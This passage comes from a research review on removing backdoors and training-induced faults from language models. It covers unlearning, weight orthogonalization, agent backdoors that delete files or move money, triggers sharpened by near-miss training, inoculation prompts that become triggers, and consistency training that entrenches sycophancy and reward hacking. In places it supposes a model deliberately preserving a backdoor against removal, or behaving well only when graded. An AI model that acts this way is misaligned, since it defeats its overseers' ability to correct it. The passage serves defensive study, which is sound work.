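- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- continuing in capitals or in lowercase

Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors over 50 training steps, with each backdoor appearing in 1% of the texts. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for another 20 steps on new texts. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of these texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger were absent. A control run used the same kind of texts without triggers.

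The control run had no effect on how often the backdoors worked, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the other results. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change letter case also suppressed the French one. Unlearning the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost untouched. The model's general ability hardly changed, with an MMLU score of 62.6% before the removals and between 62.1% and 62.7% after them.

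After Bouger and colleagues unlearned the other kinds of backdoor, the triggers for the fixed sentences "BOB" and "ALICE" still worked nearly every time. Unlearning a fixed sentence, however, did weaken some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style does. Removing it would then affect parts that other backdoors use, while removing those backdoors would not change enough of what the fixed sentence depends on. They did not test this explanation directly. The result is a problem for the whole approach because an attacker might well choose a fixed command or web address as the payload.

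To find out why some backdoors disappear together, they compared what each removal does inside the model. For every attention head and every other main component, they measured how far the removal had moved the activations on prompts that contained a given trigger. They then added up the differences between this list of distances and the list from removing that trigger's backdoor directly:

D = |s₁ − t₁| + |s₂ − t₂| + … + |s_n − t_n|

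Here s is the shift from unlearning another backdoor, t is the shift from unlearning this one, and the sum runs over all n components. Suppose there are three components, and unlearning the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If unlearning the German backdoor shifts them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, D is 0.2. If unlearning the "BOB" backdoor shifts them by 0.1, 0.4 and 0, D is 1.0.

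The trigger's success rate was lower when D was smaller. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, was between about 0.7 and 0.95 in the six models. The success rate usually stayed high until D fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

This fits the idea of shared machinery, but it is weaker evidence of a cause than the correlations suggest. Any training that disables a trigger makes the model process triggered prompts more like ordinary ones, so the activations might look similar because the backdoor stopped working. A defender also can't use D as a safety check, because calculating it requires prompts with the unknown trigger and a copy of the model with that backdoor already removed.

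Bouger and colleagues planted all eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models at once, in a short burst of training. They therefore repeated the test on Gaperon, a family of models whose original developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the 8-billion-parameter version, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other. Unlearning the lowercase backdoor, which was added later, also weakened both. Transfer can therefore occur between backdoors planted at different stages of training.

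There is less evidence of transfer between different kinds of trigger. Because every trigger was three rare words, the models may have partly learned to ignore strange three-word sequences. In a small check, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Unlearning the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the owl one. This pair might transfer poorly with any trigger, so the check doesn't show whether the change of trigger was responsible. Triggers can differ much more than this. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) points out that a trigger may be a writing style or a grammatical pattern instead of a set of words.

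### Backdoors in agents that use tools

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, August 2026) used more varied triggers and payloads. It studied agents based on Qwen3-8B that handle files, email and bank accounts in a simulated environment. The triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, and a formal style of writing. The seven payloads included deleting a directory, changing a password and transferring money. After training, the agents carried out the payload nearly every time the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

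In each experiment, Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor, planted a second one on top of it, and then measured the effect of the original trigger. They treated the original backdoor as unknown, so the second could not reuse its trigger or payload. The outcomes across 115 experiments were roughly as follows.

| What the original trigger did after the second planting | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
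| Almost nothing (erased) | 56% |
| Set off the second backdoor's payload | 19% |
| Kept its own payload | 15% |
| Kept a weak effect | 10% |

The planting step alone erased more than half of the original backdoors. But in about a fifth of the experiments, it gave the original trigger a different payload, which resembles the overwriting that Lin and colleagues described. A defender shouldn't stop after planting, because the second payload in these experiments could be as harmful as the first.

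The original payload survived only when the two backdoors used different types of trigger. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original trigger sometimes set off the new payload instead. A defender who can guess that the trigger is a location is therefore better off than one who can't, even without knowing which location.

Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to behave well when it saw the second trigger, and report that this removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. They tried two kinds of training example. In one, the agent carries out the user's task as if the trigger were absent. The original payload's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 of these runs. In the other, the agent says it has recognized the trigger, refuses the harmful action and continues with the task. The rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 of these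 runs. There were too few runs to be sure that one method is better, but training the agent to ignore the trigger seems safer.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues started with models that had two, three or four, a new backdoor erased an original in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Most of the additional backdoors that survived kept a weak effect or set off the new payload. Unlearning the new backdoor still brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a further test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned it directly, which cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors. Unlearning the trigger based on a range of internet addresses helped least with the others.

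These results separate recognizing a trigger from acting on it. Huang and colleagues could measure both because they had trained each model to announce its trigger, with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", before acting. In the three models where they checked, the agent still announced the second trigger every time after being taught to refuse. They also examined one decontaminated model with a tool that estimates which words the activations at each layer make more likely. Given the original trigger, the model behaved normally, but words related to the trigger were still among the top ten at some intermediate layers. A trigger with no visible effect may therefore still register inside the model, though this is only one example, and a model that had never learned to announce its trigger might show fainter traces.

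### What must the defender know?

Knowing a backdoor's trigger is more useful than knowing its payload, because someone who has the trigger can put it in a prompt and see the payload. Someone who knows only the payload may still not know what triggers it.

| Method | Must know the trigger? | Must know the payload? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | No | Roughly | Examples of good and bad answers |
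| BEEAR | No | Roughly | Prompts that should get a safe answer, and ordinary conversations |
| Planting and unlearning a backdoor | No | No | A planted backdoor that shares enough with the original |
| Training on the trigger itself | Yes | No | Normal answers to prompts with the trigger |
| Weight orthogonalization | Yes | Can observe it | Examples of refusal, to avoid damaging it |

Planting and unlearning a known backdoor requires the least from the defender, but the last column understates the difficulty. Bouger and colleagues found that the choice of known backdoor determined which others disappeared, and Huang and colleagues found that matching the type of trigger helped. A defender who knows nothing about the original backdoor therefore can't tell which one to plant. Planting several different kinds might help, although the fixed sentences and the original payloads that survived in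 agents suggest that this would still miss some backdoors.

Weight orthogonalization, the last method in the table, shows what a known trigger makes possible. In October 2026, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, used it to remove backdoors without any training. They subtract a model's average activations on ordinary prompts from its average activations on the same prompts with the trigger. After a small correction, the difference gives a direction b, scaled to length 1, that stands for the backdoor. They then edit the weights so that the layers can no longer write anything along it. In the simplest version, each column w of the weights that write a layer's output becomes

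w′ = w − (b · w) × b

Suppose b is (0.6, 0.8) and w is (5, 0). Then b · w is 3, and w′ is (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). The new column has no component along b, since 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0.

In one test, this simple edit also raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The full method protects four refusal directions while removing the backdoor, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

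Kim and colleagues compared their method with several others on the same backdoors. Each model had six, with payloads ranging from an insult to a secret key inserted into computer code. The table gives the average success rate of the triggers after each treatment.

| Treatment | Knows the trigger? | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Training on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
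| CROW, which penalizes abrupt changes between layers | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which studies backdoors made by the defender | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Training on the trigger with normal answers | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Weight orthogonalization | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

None of the methods that don't need the trigger worked well on both models. The only good result was CROW's on Gemma, but CROW also reduced the model's ability by 15% and raised its rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points. BD-VAX, which resembles planting and unlearning, builds backdoored variants of the model, uses them to find suspicious components, suppresses those components and then trains the model further. Its results are much worse than the 4.4% that Lin and colleagues reported for their own method, though the two studies used different models and backdoors. The comparison doesn't include LAT or BEEAR.

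Training on the real trigger did surprisingly badly. It almost eliminated the insult and the fixed refusal, which the trigger then produced at most 1% of the time. But the trigger still made the model insert the secret key into code between 84% and 92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, while the key appeared only in answers to coding requests, so the model seems to have learned to ignore the trigger in general instructions but not in coding requests. Even a defender who knows a trigger's exact words may still have to find the situations in which it works.

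Weight orthogonalization removed the key completely, perhaps because Kim and colleagues calculated the direction for that backdoor from coding prompts. It did worst on the fixed refusal in Qwen, which still appeared 11.5% or 15.5% of the time, depending on the trigger. That payload is itself a refusal, so the method had to remove nearly the same behavior it was meant to protect.

The obvious plan is to find the trigger first, then use a removal method that requires it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) describe a way to look for hidden behavior without knowing the trigger or the payload. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's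 normal behavior without its backdoor. They then run both models on a wide range of new prompts and look for large differences.

The differences are largest on the trigger itself but also appear on related prompts, which can lead an investigator toward it. One test model recited a line from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The gap between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its usual level on such prompts, and about 4 on related prompts that didn't meet the trigger condition. A more complicated trigger was harder to detect. A second model changed its political advice only when a prompt both claimed a link to the federal government and asked for a policy position, and its gap was 7 standard deviations above the usual level on the trigger and 4 on related prompts. The search also requires prompts close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had included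 a few groups of these by hand, but if the trigger were a random string of characters, there might be no related prompts that anyone would think to try.

### From planted backdoors to faults that arise in training

Many safety researchers care about planted backdoors mainly as stand-ins for faults that nobody planted, such as a model behaving well only when its input suggests that someone is watching. If LAT or unlearning can remove a planted backdoor whose trigger is unknown, it might also remove such a fault. There are several reasons to doubt that the results carry over, and at least one reason to think planted backdoors could be harder to remove.

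Most of the payloads were simple. The models switched language, wrote a fixed sentence, made a single tool call or answered requests that they would normally refuse. A model that deceives its overseers would have to judge its situation and choose among many actions, so its payload might take a different form in every conversation. A single direction in the activations may not be able to represent such behavior. However, simple payloads weren't always the easiest to remove, as the fixed sentences showed.

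Targeted LAT and BEEAR also need someone to describe the payload, which nobody can do for an unforeseen fault. Planting a known backdoor and unlearning it avoids this requirement but relies on the unknown backdoor resembling the planted one. Researchers planted both with similar methods, often in the same model within a few dozen training steps. A fault that developed over months of training on many tasks might share little with a backdoor that a defender adds in an afternoon. The Gaperon results reduce this worry somewhat, since those language backdoors dated from pretraining, but someone had planted them deliberately too.

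A planted backdoor usually has no other function in the model, so removing it does little harm. A fault that arises in training may exist because it helped the model score well, as when a model learns to cheat on coding tests because cheating earns reward. Unlearning might suppress the cheating, but further training on the same tests could teach it again. Removing the fault could also damage useful skills, as in the earlier example where v served an everyday task.

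One reason for optimism is that accidental faults may be easier to catch than backdoors, which attackers design to be hard to notice. A good backdoor responds only to an exact phrase. Accidental faults may have less precise triggers and show up faintly in ordinary training, where gradient descent or a careful tester could catch them. Haselhorst and colleagues provide a little evidence for this. Their method detected political censorship in Qwen2.5, a public model in which they had planted nothing. When they ranked groups of prompts by how differently the two models processed them, the ranking scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 for a random order. However, the method detected the censorship without removing it, and developers may well have trained it in on purpose.

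Another gap is model size. Nearly all of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Kim and colleagues also tested one with 12 billion, but the leading commercial models are far more capable. A larger model may have room to keep its backdoors in separate circuits, which would make unlearning one less likely to affect another. But it might also generalize better from "ignore this trigger" to "ignore all triggers". The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

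Finally, no model in these experiments was trying to keep its backdoor or had a goal that the backdoor served. Bouger and colleagues warn that a human attacker could design a backdoor whose internal changes are very different from those of the backdoors defenders usually remove. A capable model that wanted to preserve a behavior might do something similar during training. If it recognized the defender's planted trigger as part of a removal procedure, it could learn to ignore that trigger and go on responding to its own. This corresponds to the gated network with two separate gates, where unlearning one backdoor left nine-tenths of the other in place.

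## When does further training hide or strengthen a behavior instead of removing it?

A defender who can't find a backdoor's exact trigger may still find inputs that resemble it. Training on those inputs sometimes removes the backdoor, but it can also leave the backdoor in place and narrow the range of inputs that trigger it, which makes it harder to find.

### Training on a near miss

In the gated network, the gate opens when the detector's output a exceeds 0.9, and the real trigger sets a to 1. Suppose a red team finds an input with a = 0.95, such as a prompt that contains most of the trigger phrase. The gate outputs 9.5 − 9 = 0.5, and the harmful output is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The gradient on the payload weight v is 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The gradient on the threshold b is −2.5 × 5 = −12.5, ten times as large in magnitude. With a learning rate of 0.04, one training step lowers v from 5 to 4.95 and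 raises b from 9 to 9.5.

| Detector's output a | Harmful output before | Harmful output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.00 (real trigger) | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The red team's input is now harmless, so it produces no gradient and further training on it changes nothing. The real trigger still produces half its old output. The gate now opens only for values above 0.95 instead of 0.9, which halves the range that opens it and makes the next search harder.

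Training on near misses moves the threshold b more than the payload v because near misses only partly open the gate. The harmful output is v times the gate's value, so a small change to the gate changes the output by five times as much, while a small change to v changes it by only half as much. The gradient on b was therefore ten times the gradient on v for near misses, but only five times for the real trigger, which opens the gate fully. Training on near misses mostly corrects when the model misbehaves and hardly affects what it does when it misbehaves.

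The result also depends on the step size. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same near miss would raise b to 10.25 and close the gate to the real trigger too. With a learning rate of 0.01, b would rise toward 9.5 over many steps and stop there. A closer guess also helps, because an input with a = 0.99 would push b to at least 9.9, which leaves the real trigger with an output of about 0.5.

Work on sleeper agents in 2024 reported that adversarial training taught a language model to recognize its trigger more exactly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as a sign that such behaviors can be hard to remove once a model has learned them. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that sharpened the trigger on purpose. The attacker added training examples that paired only part of the trigger with a normal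 answer, so that the backdoor responded only to the whole trigger.

A red team that guesses part of a trigger phrase and trains the model to answer it normally uses much the same examples as the attacker. But the attacker also trains on the full trigger with the payload, which keeps the gate open for that trigger, and the red team doesn't. This difference may be why guessed triggers helped when Sheshadri and colleagues added them to LAT. In the toy calculation, training on the near miss halved the real trigger's output, which is consistent with their result. However, a developer who tests only near misses could see a harmful output of zero and wrongly conclude that the behavior is gone.

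### Harmless data alongside harmful data

A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody designed. Dubiński and colleagues studied this in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many other kinds. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones.

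Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. In half of the tests, they added a coding prompt, an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string.

The models looked safe on the standard test, which doesn't include the coding prompt. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. With the coding prompt, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when 20% of the data was insecure code, and 25.0% and 43.3% when 90% was. Replacing most of the bad data with good data thus made little difference to GPT-4o's behavior under the coding prompt.

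The trigger can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip. The training data contained only recipes, so the model had generalized both the trigger, from fish dishes to the sea, and the behavior, from poison to other kinds of harm.

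Training on a mixture of good and bad examples encourages the model to make its misbehavior conditional on context. The bad examples reward misbehavior in one context and the good examples penalize it everywhere else, so misbehaving only in that context satisfies both. Later training on harmless data differs because it no longer rewards the misbehavior.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried this second approach, training GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The misalignment rate fell to nearly zero without the coding prompt but was about ten times as high, 0.41%, with it. Two of the eight questions produced most of the misaligned answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, and the researchers present the result as hidden misalignment that standard tests would miss. But 0.41% is far below the 22.3% that remained after training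 on the 20% mixture. Here, later training on harmless data removed most of the behavior, even when the coding prompt was present.

Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, also found that ordinary safety training can work. They planted backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Further training on helpful, harmless and honest answers was effective against these backdoors but did not work well against simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. An abstract condition such as "this event is in the future" may be harder for a model to distinguish from other input than a fixed phrase is, which would make training on ordinary prompts more likely to affect the backdoor.

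Safety training can still miss behavior in settings it leaves out. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, and had become misaligned in other ways as well. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, safety training on chat-style prompts then reduced misalignment in chat-style tests to zero, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. No one had planted a trigger to cause this difference. It matched what the safety training had covered, so adding agent tasks to that training would be an obvious next step. It is harder to know what to add when the behavior depends on something less visible than the difference between a chat and an agent task.

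### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Inoculation prompting tries to prevent bad behavior from spreading by adding an instruction that asks for it to the training prompts. The aim is to make the model less likely to behave that way when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, and that it has begun using the method to train Claude.

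An instruction added during training to suppress a behavior can become a trigger for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions about personal details, whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When a question used that format, the trained model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten new models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This inoculation worked for nine of them, and seven gave the name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent. When it was present, all nine gave the name almost every time.

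Inoculation had therefore made the behavior rarer in ordinary use but much stronger under one condition. Loosely related instructions also triggered it in some models, which gave the name when told to be funny while role-playing, or even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so the wording matters, but nobody could easily have predicted which wording would be safer.

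Two features of Anthropic's training may explain its better results. First, the models learn from their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues used an instruction when training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. In tests that included the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Second, Anthropic's models reason before they answer. With DeepSeek-V3.1, training on false answers without reasoning led to a rate of 18.4%, and training on full reasoning followed by a false answer led to 3.1%. The reasoning usually included a statement that the user wanted a wrong answer, which probably gave the model a harmless reason for giving one.

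### How clean examples can create a backdoor

In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, the model would have learned the behavior from the harmful data alone, and the harmless data confined it. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which the model learned almost nothing from the harmful data until they added harmless data.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered in German, with or without the name. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. Another fresh copy, trained on the combined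 lists, answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The extra training steps can't explain the effect. Training on the German teacher's 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and training on twenty times as many of those lists produced at most 4.0% German answers. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts.

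They attribute this to ambiguity in the first dataset, where every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student could associate German with either. The task takes up most of the prompt and the name is a single word, so tying German to the task takes a smaller change to the weights than tying it to the name. Ordinary conversations contain no number task, and the student answers them in English. The added lists contain the task without the trait, which rules out the task as the cue for German and leaves the name.

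They express this in a simple statistical model that penalizes large changes to the student:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows on ordinary prompts with the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages tying the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a. q ranges from 0, when the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned data, to 1, when the clean data uses the same prompts without the trigger.

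Clarke and colleagues illustrate the model with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. Adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves L at 3%. The formula therefore predicts that similar clean data should matter most. The resemblance to the measured 0% and 72% isn't a test of the model, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration.

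The experimental results are mostly consistent with that prediction. In one experiment, the poisoned examples paired an inoculation prompt with answers that exploited a flawed grading rule. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. The other rates below are for training sets with 20% poisoned examples.

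| Clean data in the other 80% | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 6.0% |

With the best-matched clean data, only 4.5% of answers were misaligned under a normal assistant prompt. A developer would have found little wrong by testing the poisoned data by itself, or by testing the finished model only under a normal prompt.

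The effect also occurs outside language models. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small handwritten-digit recognition network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7. The training data included correctly labeled images without the patch, but only of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network labeled 9.8% of images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%.

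These results are most relevant to how backdoors form. In each experiment, the model trained on clean and poisoned examples together, so the results don't imply that clean data strengthens a backdoor that a model already has. Casper and colleagues found that later clean training entrenched trojans under some settings, but they had already planted those trojans successfully. Huang and colleagues found that planting a second backdoor redirected the first trigger to a new payload. Clarke and colleagues' work is a strong argument against responding to suspected bad training data by simply adding good data of the same kind.

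### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training usually takes its target answers from the model, whereas in the methods so far someone supplies them. It trains the model to respond similarly to related prompts, or to prefer answers that its other answers support, so developers can use it without labeling data by hand. If the model has a fault, those target answers may contain it.

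Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 model organisms with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with one of four faults. To produce sycophancy, for example, they trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The model then also confirmed wrong answers.

Five of the seven methods generate new training answers. One samples three answers from the model and keeps the one the model was most confident in, and another has the model revise its first draft. The remaining two methods use pairs of prompts that differ only in a feature that tends to cause the fault, such as a wrong answer from the user. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to answer the prompt that has the feature the same way it answers the prompt that lacks it. Activation consistency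 training (ACT) trains the model so that its hidden activations on the two prompts match. The table gives the share of runs across all seven methods in which the fault became less common, and the average percentage-point change in the fault's rate for ACT and BCT.

| Fault | Runs with improvement | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
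| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Reliance on misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT cut the share of answers showing reward hacking by more than 50 percentage points but made sycophancy considerably worse. Earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with ACT and BCT, but they started from ordinary models whose answers to the clean prompts were mostly sound. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already sycophantic, so their answers to the clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and the training reproduced that behavior.

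For methods that pick the best of several answers, Africa and Mani proved a condition that determines the direction of the effect. Selection increases misalignment if answers with higher scores are more likely to be misaligned, and decreases it if they are less likely to be. Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 40% of the high-scoring answers are misaligned but only 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is misaligned 30% of the time. If the method generates two answers and keeps the better one, it keeps a high-scoring answer 75% of the time, and the chance of misalignment is

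0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%

With four answers to choose from, the chance is about 39%. If the two percentages were swapped, choosing from two answers would lower the chance to 25%.

The proof is valid, but it explains little of what happened in most of the experiments. When Africa and Mani sorted answers by score, the misalignment rate varied by less than ten percentage points in most cases. In a reward hacking test, generating a single answer, with no selection, worked about as well as choosing among several. They conclude that most of the change came from the new training answers as a whole, which differed in style and content from the model's usual output.

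Sycophancy seems to be an exception. Training on one answer per prompt, with no selection or revision, lowered the sycophancy rate by 0.7 points. Training on the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points, and training on revised drafts raised it by 7.8. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is so uniform. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms, from repeating a question to guessing at the tests. By their measure, the answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

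The effect of consistency training also depended on a model's earlier training. Among Llama 3.1 models, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in those without instruction training but barely changed it in those with it. Compliance with harmful requests, a fault the researchers had not planted, also rose, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on the StrongReject scale of 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Africa and Mani did not test a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They expect such a fault to be coherent, like sycophancy, which would make it a poor candidate for consistency training.

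ACT and LAT both try to keep a model's behavior stable when its activations change. LAT, however, trains toward an answer the developer supplies, so the model's own fault isn't built into the target. This protection is weaker in versions of LAT that use the model's original responses as the standard for good behavior. Those versions assume that the model already responds well to ordinary prompts, which is reasonable for a backdoor but less so for a fault like sycophancy that is always present.

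### Does more varied training favor seeking reward?

If a model behaves well only in its training situations, the usual advice is to train it in more situations. This discourages behaviors tied to a particular context, but it may favor a general strategy that developers don't want.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards and does that, whatever the task.

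A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer trains a model on 12,000 practice attempts. With 10 tasks, the model gets 1,200 attempts to learn the habits that suit each one, but with 1,000 tasks it gets only 12, which may be too few. In both cases, it can use all 12,000 attempts to learn a strategy that transfers fully between tasks. Training will therefore favor that strategy more as the tasks become more varied, provided that it earns more reward than the half-learned habits do.

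If a model's strategy is to seek reward, it will look good throughout training because its behavior is being graded. It may behave differently once it concludes that nobody is grading it. Training it on more situations could then remove many narrow faults while strengthening its reward seeking, a broad fault that none of those situations reveals.

The evidence that this happens is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They used made-up documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before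 and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it shows that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers need not produce a measurable preference for pleasing the grader.

The general strategy a model learns can also be a good one. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Their models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behavior, including some in areas the training had left out, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The same argument about variety applies here, since honesty and trying to help also carry over from one task to the next.

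The graders probably determine which of these strategies gains the most. If every grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that tries to please the grader earns the same reward as one that tries to do the task well, and a greater variety of tasks favors neither. Each loophole in a grader gives an advantage to the model that tries to please it. Adding a thousand tasks with carelessly written graders could therefore do more harm than adding fifty with careful ones, even though the larger set covers more situations.

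### Could latent adversarial training scramble a model's internals?

LAT has its own version of the near-miss problem. Training can lower the loss under perturbed activations either by stopping an internal switch from causing harm or by changing the network so that the adversary no longer finds the switch. Commenters raised this worry soon after LAT was first proposed in 2022, asking whether it would push a model toward "encrypted" internals.

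A small addition to the gated network shows how this could start. Give the payload a threshold of its own, t, which begins at 0:

y = v × ReLU(gate + δ − t)

As in the earlier LAT example, v starts at 5 and the disturbance δ is 0.4, so the harmful output is again 2. The gradient is 0.8 on v and −2 × 5 = −10 on t. With a learning rate of 0.04, one step lowers v only to about 4.97 but raises t to 0.4. The adversary's disturbance now has no effect, so the loss is zero and training stops. The real trigger still opens the gate to 1 and produces a harmful output of 4.97 × (1 − 0.4), or about 3.

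LAT would have kept shrinking v if the extra threshold had not given gradient descent a faster way to lower the adversarial loss while leaving most of the payload in place. The payload also became harder to detect, without any intent in the network to hide it, because an adversary that starts near zero must now cross a flat stretch up to 0.4.

With a stronger adversary that can add δ = 1, the same learning rate raises t to 1 in one step, and the real trigger no longer produces anything. This supports Jermyn's suggestion to loosen the adversary's limits as training proceeds. Giving the adversary more computation may also help.

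Defenders of LAT also argue that robustness may be easier to learn than concealment. A general safeguard against harmful behavior works whatever triggers the behavior, while concealment would require the network to block every trigger the adversary might find, at every layer it can disturb. Gradient descent favors whichever change lowers the loss fastest. That will probably be a general safeguard if the adversary keeps finding new ways to trigger the behavior, but patching each one may be quicker if it keeps using the same few.

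A model might try to preserve its bad behavior by deliberately scrambling its internals. It would have to control its activations in a way that steers the gradient, which Conjecture's analysis found extremely difficult under ordinary supervised training. The accidental form of the problem seems more likely in current models because it requires only a weak adversary and a threshold that can move.

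Researchers could test for a relocated switch by training a model organism with LAT and then attacking it in ways the training did not include, using larger perturbations, perturbations at other layers and the real trigger. If the switch had moved, the model would resist the attacks it was trained on but be vulnerable to the new ones. Entrenched trojans like those in Casper and colleagues' experiments would be a good place to start, since either a relocated switch or a badly chosen perturbation bound could have caused them.

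## Is the behavior removed or only suppressed?

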